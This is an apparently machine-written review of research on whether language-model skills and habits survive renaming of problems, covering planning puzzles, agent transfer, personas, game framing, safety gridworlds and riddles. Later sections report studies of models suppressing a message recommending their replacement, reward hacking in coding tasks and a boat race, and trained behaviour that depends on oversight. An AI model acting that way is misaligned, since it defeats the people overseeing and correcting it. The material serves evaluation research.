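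But Barzdukas and colleagues created the split between Alice and Bob themselves. They present the result as proof that such a failure can happen, and don't expect natural failures to look much like it. An ordinary model probably doesn't have a policy of solving problems about blocks but refusing the same problems about wagons. It could have a milder split, such as working carefully through text that looks like an exam and answering other text quickly. Training on exam-like problems might then strengthen the careful policy only where the text looks familiar.

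### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Agents learn how to gather information and recover from mistakes as well as how to answer questions, so they have more to carry over to a new setting. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models in one of five text environments and tested them in the other four. The environments involve shopping on a website, answering questions with a search engine, making items in a game, doing household tasks and moving around a grid.

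In the environment used for training, the 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 51 points and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 41. In the other environments, their average gains were only 3.3 and 3.4 points.

These environments differ in rules and controls as well as words, so the small gains don't measure a renaming gap. Habits learned in one environment do seem to carry over to another. Training the larger model to answer questions with a search engine raised its score in the shopping environment by 18 points, because it had learned to search for the key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on the grid lowered its shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%. The grid environment lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list.

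In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training seemed to carry over better from environments that gave the agent more information to sort through and required harder planning. Similar wording, according to them, does not explain why training in one environment helps in another. Practice on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban helped more with simulated laboratory tasks than practice on household tasks did, even though the household and laboratory tasks involve similar actions.

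Liu and colleagues then added small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent saw during training, which consistently improved its performance in other environments. The effect is plausible, since an agent can't rely on everything in a description if some of it is unrelated to the goal.

*Playing with Fire*, a study of the cooperative card game Hanabi, comes closer to changing only the presentation. Models played through three scaffolds, the programs that describe the game to the model and pass on its moves. A 4-billion-parameter model made large gains on the scaffolds it trained with, but they didn't carry over to one it hadn't used. A 120-billion-parameter model, which was better at Hanabi to begin with, improved on every scaffold held back from training. The scaffolds also differ in how much they reveal about the game, so the small model faced more than new wording. Even so, the result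 resembles the one with zoos and schools, where gains from reinforcement learning carried over only if the model already had some relevant skill.

### Shuffling the names during training

If names stay the same throughout training, a model can earn the same reward by learning what they usually mean as by reading the rules. Changing the names in every problem prevents this, because a habit such as "choose Direction 1 to go right" will work only by luck. Belcamino and colleagues' anonymised variant changed the names this way for written plans. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did so for an agent that must discover the meanings by acting.

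Their game, FrozenLake-Obscure, is played on a small grid with holes. The agent sees the map and must reach a goal in a limited number of moves. Each move, it chooses Direction 1, 2, 3 or 4, which correspond to up, down, left and right in an order that changes with each new environment. There are 24 possible orders, and the agent isn't told which one applies, but it can find out by moving and seeing where it ends up.

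The order stays the same for four tasks in a row. After each task, the agent writes itself a hint for the next one. A good hint might be that Direction 1 is right and Direction 4 is left. Training rewards the agent for success on later tasks as well as the current one, which encourages it to write accurate hints and to learn something useful even from a failed attempt.

The table shows how training changed the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

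| Position in the sequence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First task | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Fourth task | 0.28 | 0.76 |

No amount of skill could bring the first score close to 1. If three of the four squares around the starting position are holes, an agent that doesn't know the order has a 75% chance of falling into one on its first move. Training helped most on the fourth task, when the agent has had time to work out the order. Since the order is new in each environment, the model can't have stored it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and instead learned how to find and use it.

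The model also did better on larger maps and in sequences of eight tasks. After training on this game alone, it improved at combining invented elements by unknown recipes and at moving files in a simulated computer terminal. Chen and colleagues urge caution about the terminal result because later tasks in a sequence went no better than earlier ones, so the model wasn't benefiting from what it had learned about that particular terminal.

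This game hides much less than a domain written in random strings. The prompt says that the four actions are the four directions, and the map always uses the same symbols, so the agent only has to match four names with four known effects.

Shuffling also has to be even. Chen and colleagues show why with a choice between two actions. In one context, action 1 earns 0.6 and action 2 earns 0.4, and in the other context the rewards are reversed. An agent that reads the context always earns 0.6. If the first context occurs with probability *ρ*, an agent that always picks action 1 earns on average

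0.6*ρ* + 0.4(1 − *ρ*) = 0.4 + 0.2*ρ*

Without reading the context, an agent can score 0.5 when the two contexts are equally common, so reading it is clearly worthwhile. When the first context occurs 90% of the time, the agent can score 0.58 without reading the context, and reading it adds only 0.02. Chen and colleagues prove that, in this setting, sufficiently balanced training produces an agent that uses the context, whereas unbalanced training teaches it to prefer one action. Ordinary training on Blocksworld is the extreme case because "pick up" always means the same thing, so a model trained that way may never have needed to read the definition.

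### Learning without changing the weights

The agent in FrozenLake-Obscure learns in two ways. Training changes its weights over thousands of games. The agent then learns the directions of a particular environment by writing them down. This second kind of learning is called learning in context, because everything the model learns is in the text it receives. It can take effect after a single game, but it disappears if the text is deleted.

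*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies learning in context with 20 new text games whose rules are hidden and often strange. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and working hard doesn't. Agents play each game several times and can keep a record of earlier attempts, but their weights never change.

In ten of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same. Li and colleagues compared these games with control versions that stayed the same in every attempt. They measured learning by the slope of a line fitted to the scores over ten attempts, so a slope of 4 means the score rose by about four points per attempt. The table shows the slopes for seven models, all using OpenCode, a program that lets a model run commands and keep files.

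| Model | Same details each time | Changing details | Share of slope kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 | 113% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 | 86% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 3.72 | 1.78 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 | 46% |

Sonnet 5 learned fastest when nothing changed, but it lost more than half of its improvement per attempt when the details varied. Opus 5 kept about 86% of its improvement. In a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Some weaker agents remembered which menu position had worked and chose it again after the menu changed.

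These agents have only just learned the game, but they make the same mistake as a model that has memorised a plan. They record what worked but not why. Copying a successful sequence of actions works well in an identical game, so the slope in the control version reflects both understanding and copying. Changing the details makes copying less useful.

Slopes are an imperfect measure because an agent that does well on its first attempt has little room to improve. They can also depend as much on the program running the model as on the model itself. When GPT-5.6-SOL ran in OpenCode, changing the details cut its slope by about half. In Codex, OpenAI's own coding program, its slope was 2.51 with the same details and 2.71 with changing ones.

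How an agent stores its experience also matters. Li and colleagues compared several methods using Kimi K3 and found that giving it the full record of earlier attempts worked better overall than giving it summaries or extracted rules. An agent writing a summary can turn one failure into a false rule. In a game about making gems, an agent using Opus 5 saw one combination fail and then told itself to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. The full record at least preserves the evidence, so the agent can reinterpret it.

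Lessons stored as text are easier to check than lessons stored in weights. Anyone can see that the hint "Direction 1 is right" will fail in the next environment, but a preference for Direction 1 in the weights shows up only when someone changes the directions.

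## Whether habits and goals carry over to a new setting

Before releasing an agent, developers test how it behaves in a few invented situations, such as whether it hides a mistake or interferes with its own shutdown. They can't test every workplace where people will use it, so they assume that it will behave the same way there. Success rates don't test this assumption, because an agent can complete the same task in two settings and behave well in only one. At worst, developers miss a problem entirely because their test uses the wrong words, as with the model that answered questions under one tag and refused them under another.

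Under the matching condition, a habit carries over if the agent chooses action *a* in state *s* as often as it chooses *f(a)* in *f(s)*. A goal is harder to observe, because an agent with one fixed goal may need different actions in different settings. An exact renaming removes this difficulty because matching actions have matching results, so an agent that cares only about those results has no reason to act differently when the words change.

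### Three investigations and ten personas

The fullest evidence on habits comes from the three games about a disease outbreak, an IT fault and a diamond theft. In each, the agent works out what kind of problem it faces, identifies the specific problem, traces it and answers a final question, such as the treatment or the method of the crime. It can use each source only once per stage. After each stage, the game clears everything from the agent's context except its last answer. Every menu option has a label for its type of action, so nobody has to interpret what the agent did.

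Wang and colleagues gave each of three models ten personas, such as one that prefers conversation and one that trusts first impressions. Each persona played seven cases per game and repeated each case three times. The table shows each type of action as a percentage of all the agents' actions, leaving out moves.

| Action | Model | Disease | IT fault | Mansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Llama 3.1 70B | 21 | 52 | 36 |
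| | GPT-4o | 24 | 58 | 39 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 27 | 63 | 46 |
| Talk | Llama 3.1 70B | 39 | 8 | 21 |
| | GPT-4o | 29 | 6 | 18 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 30 | 6 | 14 |
| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| | GPT-4o | 6 | 7 | 19 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 4 | 14 |

All three models changed their habits in the same direction. The story had a far larger effect than the persona on every habit except Llama's moving, where the persona's effect was slightly larger.

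The size of this difference depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose. Half of the personas, such as the confident and decisive one, don't imply any particular action, so there was little reason to expect them to change the mix of actions. Direct orders had more effect. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to spend at least 60% of its actions on one type, that type became more common in eight of nine combinations of order and game. But its share differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between games, and an order to run more tests had no effect in the mansion game.

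The researchers argue that the habits are stereotypes from the training text, since doctors in stories consult people and engineers read documentation. They also say that the habits hurt performance in two of the three games, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the IT game, reading correlated with success for every model. In the disease game, talking correlated negatively with success for GPT-4o (−0.29) but positively for Llama (+0.18). The negative correlation might mean only that an agent in trouble asks more people for help.

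The small differences in the number of characters and documents can't explain much of the pattern. The IT game has the fewest characters, but that would reduce random talking by less than a third, and the actual share of talking was about four-fifths lower than in the disease game. The mansion game has the most documents, yet agents read most in the IT game. But these counts don't show whether documents are equally informative in each game. If the IT documents contain more of the answer, reading them more often is sensible and has little to do with stereotypes.

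Wang and colleagues also replaced the action words with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA" but kept the story. GPT-4o's habits did not weaken. In the disease game, the share of its actions spent talking rose from 31% to 52%. The size of this increase is uncertain because there were only seven sessions per game, but the words "read" and "talk" clearly weren't the source of the habits.

The researchers predicted in advance that a fourth game, set in a kitchen, would produce more talking than the average of the first three. GPT-4o did talk more (21% compared with 18%), but this was an easy prediction to get right because the IT game pulls the average down.

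### How consistent a persona is

The same researchers tested whether any persona keeps its character from one story to the next. They trained a classifier to recognise the ten personas from behaviour in one game, then tried it on another. It was right 10.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. But this test is too harsh, because the classifier can fail even if the personas still differ in the new game. When it was trained on the IT game, where agents rarely talk, it labelled 97% of the sessions in the disease game as the sociable persona, because it was reacting to the change of story.

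Their consistency index avoids this problem by comparing each persona only with the others in the same game. They measured 16 features of behaviour, including the share of each action and how often the agent revisited a location. For each feature, let *b* be the persona's average in a game, *μ* the average over all personas in that game, and *σ* their standard deviation. The persona's relative score is

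*z* = (*b* − *μ*) / *σ*

Each persona then has a profile of 16 relative scores per game. With *r* as the correlation between two profiles, the index is the average over the three pairs of games:

index = (*r*(disease, IT) + *r*(disease, mansion) + *r*(IT, mansion)) / 3

An index near 1 means the persona stands out from the others in the same ways in every setting, while an index near 0 means its distinctive habits don't carry over. A persona can score highly even if it talks far less in the IT game, as long as it still talks more than the other personas there.

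A persona that is dependable in one model may not be in another. The sociable persona had the highest average index, but its scores varied from 0.80 for Llama to 0.29 for GPT-OSS and 0.22 for GPT-4o. The confident persona scored 0.73 for Llama and −0.15 for GPT-OSS. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels, 5% of the results were above 0.33. With the real labels, no persona on GPT-4o reached that level.

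Wang and colleagues think personas carry over when their descriptions include concrete actions. To test this, they rewrote the sociable persona for GPT-4o. The original "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", while the new one values "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". They ran 63 sessions with each version.

| Pair of games | Correlation with action words | Correlation without them |
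|---|---|---|
| Disease and IT | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Disease and mansion | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| IT and mansion | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Average (the index) | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The researchers' figure of a 95% reduction is accurate but less decisive than it sounds, because the index started low and most of the fall comes from one pair of games. The confidence interval for the change runs from −0.38 to −0.04. The new description is also much harder to understand, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of lacking action words from the effect of being unclear.

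A second persona, which aims to examine every source once, fell from 0.86 to 0.37 after a similar rewrite. The starting value is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the same persona had an index of about zero on the same model, so the drop may not be the stronger support it appears to be. Counting action words in the descriptions also didn't significantly predict which personas would carry over. Naming the desired action in a prompt is still sensible, but it doesn't guarantee the same conduct in a new setting.

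Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and GPT-OSS from 2025. Newer models solve renamed problems much better, so their habits might also depend less on the story. Nobody seems to have tested them on the three games, but comparable results exist for another kind of game.

### The same incentives in another story

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give an exact condition for retelling such a game. The actions must match one to one, and every pair of matching choices must give each player *i* the same payoff *u*:

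*u′ᵢ*(*f(a₁)*, *f(a₂)*) = *uᵢ*(*a₁*, *a₂*)

They applied this idea to an older experiment by Lorè and Heydari, in which each model played 300 times per story. In one story, two chief executives meet on business, and in the other, two friends look for a compromise. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Model | Business meeting | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 98.7% |
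| Llama 2 | 3.3% | 91.3% |

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues estimated these rates from published charts, but errors in reading the charts could not explain GPT-4's 99-point gap. Someone who had tested GPT-4 only in the business story would have predicted that it never cooperates.

GPT-4 may not have made a mistake, though. People also cooperate more when an experimenter describes the game as being about a community instead of a market. A story about friends gives a player some reason to care about the other player's payoff, even though the payoff table stays the same.

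Newer models still show the pattern. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dangerous situations, including 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas. In one of these, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each model played both sides. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, both sides cooperated 47% of the time on average, ranging from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the prompt contained only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time.

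This comparison removes more than names. A story about weapons includes people who might die, whom a table of two players' payoffs leaves out. Another experiment is cleaner because it kept each story and added the payoffs as numbers. The share of choices that were best for both sides together fell by 10.6 percentage points across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is a disaster. Several GPT-5 models changed considerably, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed. A test that uses bare payoffs can therefore make some models look more selfish than they would be in a realistic situation, and no single correction works for all of them.

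### Which details change conduct

Not every change of wording matters. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, varied 12 details of 11 workplace scenarios and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. In each scenario, the model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended replacing the model.

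Six of the details were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. They included whether the model's goal conflicted with the users' and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning. The researchers estimated all the effects together:

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(*b* + *c₁* + *c₂* + … + *c₁₂*)

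Here *b* is a baseline for each model and scenario, and each *c* is the effect of one detail. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to 50%.

Strategic and non-strategic details explained behaviour about equally well. Most of the non-strategic influence came from explicit instructions, such as telling the model to act independently. The eight tag names had very small effects. Researchers had suspected that models recognise one of these names, which is common in published safety tests, and it did change the behaviour of the most capable models, but only slightly. So changing an arbitrary label can have almost no effect even when changing the whole story does affect behaviour.

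An agent that suppresses a message to avoid being replaced should do so less often when suppressing it can't prevent the replacement. In the result most relevant to goals, whether misbehaving would work had only a small effect on the models' behavior. This is some evidence that the models were responding more to the drama of the situation than to the consequences. However, Järviniemi and colleagues described this detail less prominently than the threats and conflicts, so they caution that the models may not have noticed it.

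They also doubt that their results would carry over to ordinary use. The behaviour was so rare at first that they had to adjust the scenarios to produce it, and some models' responses included the suspicion that the scenario was a test. Irrelevant text increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on it in Google's.

Familiar objects can also draw an agent away from its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which changes the layout but not the difficulty, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key first. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its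 wrong moves took it towards the key.

The agent reached the goal in nearly all of these attempts, so its success rate shows little effect from the detour. It may have learned from other games that keys are worth collecting. Replacing the key with a meaningless object would test this. If the agent ignored the new object, it had collected the key because it was a key, but if it collected the new object too, it probably collects whatever it finds.

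### A safe score from a misread symbol

An agent can also behave safely in a test because it has misunderstood the test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small grid environments for studying unsafe behaviour in agents that learn from rewards. In one of them, the path to the goal crosses a tile marked I, which has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. Pressing a button marked B, off the direct route, disables the tile. A safe agent should head for the goal without pressing the button, even though it may be stopped.

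According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points, while the route past the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. The environment's hidden safety score counts only the episodes without an interruption, so an agent that takes the direct route gets a high safety score even though it often fails to reach the goal.

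Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these environments into text for language models. In this one, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a nearly perfect safety score of 41.27 and an average visible reward of −1.64. Both are close to what the direct route should produce. An interrupted agent loses a point per step until the 50-step limit, so the expected visible reward is (42 − 50) / 2 = −4.

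But Qwen's written reasoning shows that it thought the I was an item to collect, so it hadn't accepted the risk of interruption. It walked onto the tile, and when the tile stopped it, Qwen concluded that the item "must have been picked up". The prompt had told it only that it was the A in the grid and could move in four directions. Çağatan and Zhao left out the rules on purpose, so that models couldn't imitate safe behaviour from descriptions of this well-known test. The safety score therefore doesn't show what Qwen would do if it knew that the tile could stop it.

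A renamed version could have exposed the mistake without anyone reading the reasoning. The simplest one swaps the two letters, so that I marks the button and B marks the interruption tile. The rules and the safe route stay the same. An agent that collects anything marked I would now detour to the button and disable the interruption, so behaviour that had looked safe would become unsafe. Testing several other pairs of symbols would show whether the result depends on these two letters.

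To show how the agent would respond to a risk it understands, the prompt must explain both tiles as well as use new symbols, and only the names in the explanation should change between versions. Pressing the button then guarantees 38 points, compared with an expected −4 for leaving it alone, so an agent pursuing points has a strong reason to press it. If the agent understood this and still left the button alone under every set of names, its safety score would be much more informative.

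*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* recasts five of the gridworld problems as office tasks, including a database migration and a compliance review. If the rules of the two versions match closely enough, testers could check whether an agent that behaves safely on the grid also behaves safely in the office tasks.

Çağatan and Zhao found another misreading when they trained smaller models by reinforcement learning. In a grid surrounded by water, the models seemed to mistake the water for the goal, perhaps because entering either one ends the episode. They also lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering, so training reinforced the mistake. The models apparently hadn't learned that the water was dangerous, although an observer might call their behavior reckless.

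Missing information doesn't explain every failure. In a boat race, the agent should complete laps, but it can also collect points by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. The Thinking version scored 48 without that instruction.

### Cheating learned in coding tasks

The back-and-forth boat is an example of *reward hacking*, gaining reward without doing the intended task. If training teaches a model to cheat in one setting, the model might learn a few tricks that work there, or it might learn to seek reward by any available means. The second would be more worrying because it would carry over to settings that look nothing like the training.

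In 2026 researchers examined this by training two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on coding tasks with loopholes in the scoring. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was about to. They then cheated more than the original models in some environments that weren't part of this training, especially those that involved code or had an obvious way of scoring.

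The transfer was uneven. In some new environments, the models tried one trick and gave up, or never looked for an available loophole. Their behavior barely changed on tests for wider misconduct, such as sabotage or helping malicious users, although in some earlier experiments learning to cheat had made models misbehave more broadly. The researchers' best guess is that their models had learned a collection of tricks and at most a weak general drive to cheat.

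The new environments differed in structure as well as wording. They had different loopholes, which took different skills to find, so this wasn't a pure renaming test. A model that doesn't cheat in a new environment may lack the tendency to cheat, or it may have failed to find the loophole. The researchers suspected that limited ability explained part of the result.

A renaming test would keep the loophole in a training task and change the rest. For example, a tester could turn a task about sorting invoices into one about scheduling trains, with new names for the files and functions but the same flaw in the scoring. If the model stopped cheating, its cheating would depend on the old wording. If it continued, the cheating would carry over to at least a new description of the same loophole, though this wouldn't show that the model would look for a different one.

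In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that an unwanted trained behaviour that depended on oversight persisted when they reworded its cues.

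## What success and failure under renaming establish

The same score on a renamed test can have different causes. The model trained on Alice and Bob's answers could answer questions under one tag but scored zero on them under the other. QwQ-32B solved some renamed problems quickly because it recognised the puzzle. To interpret a score, we need to know which explanations the test could rule out.

### What a pass rules out

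Suppose a model solves Blocksworld problems just as often after some of the words are replaced with new random strings. If the renaming was faithful and the test was large enough, the model's success didn't depend on the words that changed. It may still depend on the words that stayed the same, such as "block" and "table" in a test that renames only the actions.

Renaming leaves the rules unchanged, so passing a renaming test doesn't show that a model can handle new rules. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) tested new wording and new rules separately in one small system, which reads a written policy and picks an action from a menu. The researchers trained it on pairs of policies that differed in a single clause. It was then right 99 to 100% of the time on rules in unfamiliar wording, and it answered correctly for both policies in 98.7% of new pairs, compared with 30% for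 the baseline. Despite its near-perfect score on new wording, it scored only 73% when a policy combined an exception with a threshold. It scored 100% on one kind of rule it hadn't trained on and 73% on another.

Accuracy can also fall as problems get larger, without any renaming. With ordinary names, o1-preview solved nearly all the small Blocksworld problems in 2024 but fewer than a quarter of the large ones.

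A pass also doesn't show that the model's written reasoning produced its answer, since the model can describe a different method from the one it used to reach the plan. *RFEval* (2026) examines this by inserting reasoning for a different conclusion, then recording which answer each later part of the output supports. A renaming test could similarly insert a false statement about what "feast" does. If the plan stayed the same and the model never corrected the statement, its written reasoning probably had little influence on the plan.

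### What a failure leaves unexplained

A clear drop in performance under a faithful renaming shows that the new words affected the model. The model may have been recalling solutions tied to the old words, but it may also have misread a rule, missed something the old names conveyed or run out of tokens.

One way to investigate a failure under renaming is to ask the model to translate the problem back into ordinary names. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, translation restored nearly all of o4-mini's lost performance on the task of reaching an object. In Blocksworld it raised the success rate only from 0.40 to 0.64, compared with 0.92 under ordinary names. More than half of the loss remained, either because some translations were wrong or because o4-mini still planned badly after a correct one. Comparing its translations with the correct ones would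 show which.

Even a full recovery wouldn't rule out memorisation, because translating the problem into ordinary words restores the familiar text along with the meaning. Translating it into a new theme, such as the rail yard, is a better check because it restores the meaning without the text the model may have memorised.

Another check is to ask simple questions about the rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used such questions to test whether models understood the unusual conditions in its tasks. For Mystery Blocksworld, a tester could ask what must be true before anyone can feast b from c. If a model answers correctly but still can't plan, its problem goes beyond reading individual rules.

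### How far one result should shift the odds

Consider two hypotheses about a model that does well on the original problems. Either it relies on memorised wording, or it uses the rules. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a test result on the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the model uses the rules) / P(result if it relies on wording)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model is equally likely to be using the rules or relying on memorised wording, and that it passes if it scores about as well on the renamed version as on the original. A model that uses the rules passes a clearly written new version 90% of the time, and a model that relies on wording passes 10% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, making them 9 to 1 in favour of the rules. A failure makes them 9 to 1 in favour of memorised wording.

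Now suppose the renamed version is also harder to read, so a model that uses the rules passes only half the time. A failure is then quite likely under either hypothesis, and the odds in favour of memorised wording rise only to 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1. The failure raises the probability of memorised wording from 50% to 64%, instead of to 90%.

| Invented test | Passes if it uses the rules | Passes if it relies on wording | Odds after a pass | Odds after a failure |
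|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and new | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 for rules | 9 to 1 for wording |
| Harder to read | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 for rules | 1.8 to 1 for wording |
| Already published | 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 for rules | 4 to 1 for wording |

The last row is for a renamed version that may have leaked into the training data. A model that relies on wording could then pass by memorising the new words too, so a leak mainly weakens the evidence from a pass, whereas harder reading mainly weakens the evidence from a failure.

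The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A pass on the clear new test would move someone who began at 4 to 1 in favour of memorised wording to only 2.25 to 1 in favour of the rules.

The odds from separate results can be multiplied together only if the results are independent. Ten independent failures at 1.8 to 1 each would multiply the odds by about 357, but if all ten problems use the same confusing vocabulary, the evidence is closer to that from a single failure. Reducing a score to a pass or a failure also discards information. For example, GPT-4's near-total failure on Mystery Blocksworld is much stronger evidence for memorised wording than a moderate drop would be.

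The two hypotheses also leave out mixtures of reasoning and reciting. Wu and colleagues found that models that did better on ordinary tasks usually did better on altered ones, and concluded that the two can coexist. A third possibility is that the model recognizes the original problem despite the new names.

### Recognising a puzzle in disguise

A model can solve a renamed problem by working out what the new names stand for, applying a method it already knows, and translating the answer into the new names. The known method for Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up, is easy and works for any number of blocks. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often used it.

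Given a disguised version of Blocksworld, the fine-tuned planner in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* wrote actions such as "put down object 1", although neither that version nor the original contained anything called "object 1". The researchers suggest, as an optimistic interpretation, that the planner had connected the disguised problem to the original. If so, it did not translate its answer back into the disguised version's terms.

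There is a good case for counting recognition as reasoning. If the names are new random strings, the model has to use the rules to notice which facts each action requires and changes. Lequen and colleagues proved that matching two sets of rules is a hard problem in general. Mathematicians also make progress by showing that a new problem is an old one in another form, and this isn't usually considered recitation. After recognizing the problem, the model must still apply the method correctly to an arrangement of blocks it hasn't seen.

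A model may recognise a renamed problem by its new names rather than its structure. In 2023, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* published the Blocksworld rules with random strings as names, such as "1jpkithdyjmlikck" for picking up a block, so this version could easily have ended up in training data. That would explain why QwQ-32B recognised Blocksworld only when the names were random strings, and it makes this recognition poor evidence that the model had understood the structure.

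A memorised vocabulary is less likely to explain the success of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport in Corrêa and colleagues' new tasks. If its success depended on recognition, it should have lost more tasks in the other four domains. But it lost seven in each group, going from 104 solved tasks to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. The comparison is rough, because the net loss in the recognised domains includes a loss of seven tasks in Floortile and a gain of four in Transport.

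Recognising a structure from its rules seems to count as reasoning, but it shows only that the model can reduce a problem to one it knows. A model that could do nothing else could not solve a problem with no familiar counterpart.

Changing a rule helps to separate the cases. Suppose block c is on block a, blocks b and d stand alone on the table, and the goal is to have a on b. The usual method begins by moving c to the table. If a new rule forbids putting blocks on the table, the problem still takes four steps: unstack c from a, stack c on d, pick up a, and stack a on b. When the whole problem is written in random strings, a model that recognises Blocksworld and reproduces the usual method will break the new rule at the second step, which a model that works from the stated rules can avoid. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) similarly adds constraints to familiar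 domains such as Blocksworld and disguises the results.

A stronger test uses a completely new domain, written once in ordinary words and once in random strings. A model that depends on recognising known puzzles should do badly on both versions, and one that depends on meaningful names should do badly only on the random strings. The new domain must be about as hard as the familiar ones, or a failure might only mean that its problems were harder.

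### Familiar wording with changed rules

The complementary test keeps the words and changes the rules, so a model that repeats the familiar answer fails, as Claude did with the suitcase story.

Wu and colleagues made such changes to 11 kinds of task in 2023. In one, the models added two-digit numbers in unusual bases. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, we add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three ones. We write 3 and carry 1, so the answer is 63 instead of the 62 we would get in base 10.

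The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy when it wrote out its steps. The last column is for a simpler check, in which it had to give the number after a given one.

| Base | No worked examples | 16 worked examples | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 usually knew how to count in base 9, so misunderstanding the base can't explain most of its 60-point drop in addition from base 10 to base 9. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Both results suggest that its addition skill was partly tied to familiar sums. But after 16 worked examples, the gap between bases 10 and 9 shrank to 11.5 points. GPT-4 could mostly apply the method once it had seen it, so the original 60-point drop reflected its default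 behavior more than its ability.

Rule changes can make a problem harder, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A sum in base 9, for instance, has slightly more digits on average. Other researchers have avoided this objection by making the altered problem easier.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. Nine models answered every riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six riddles each.

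| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

About 91% of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked for the rest. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version, which is strong evidence that recall helped with the originals and hurt with the altered versions.

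However, a model can memorize a riddle and still avoid giving the stock answer when a change to the riddle makes that answer wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, but Gemini did far better on the altered versions.

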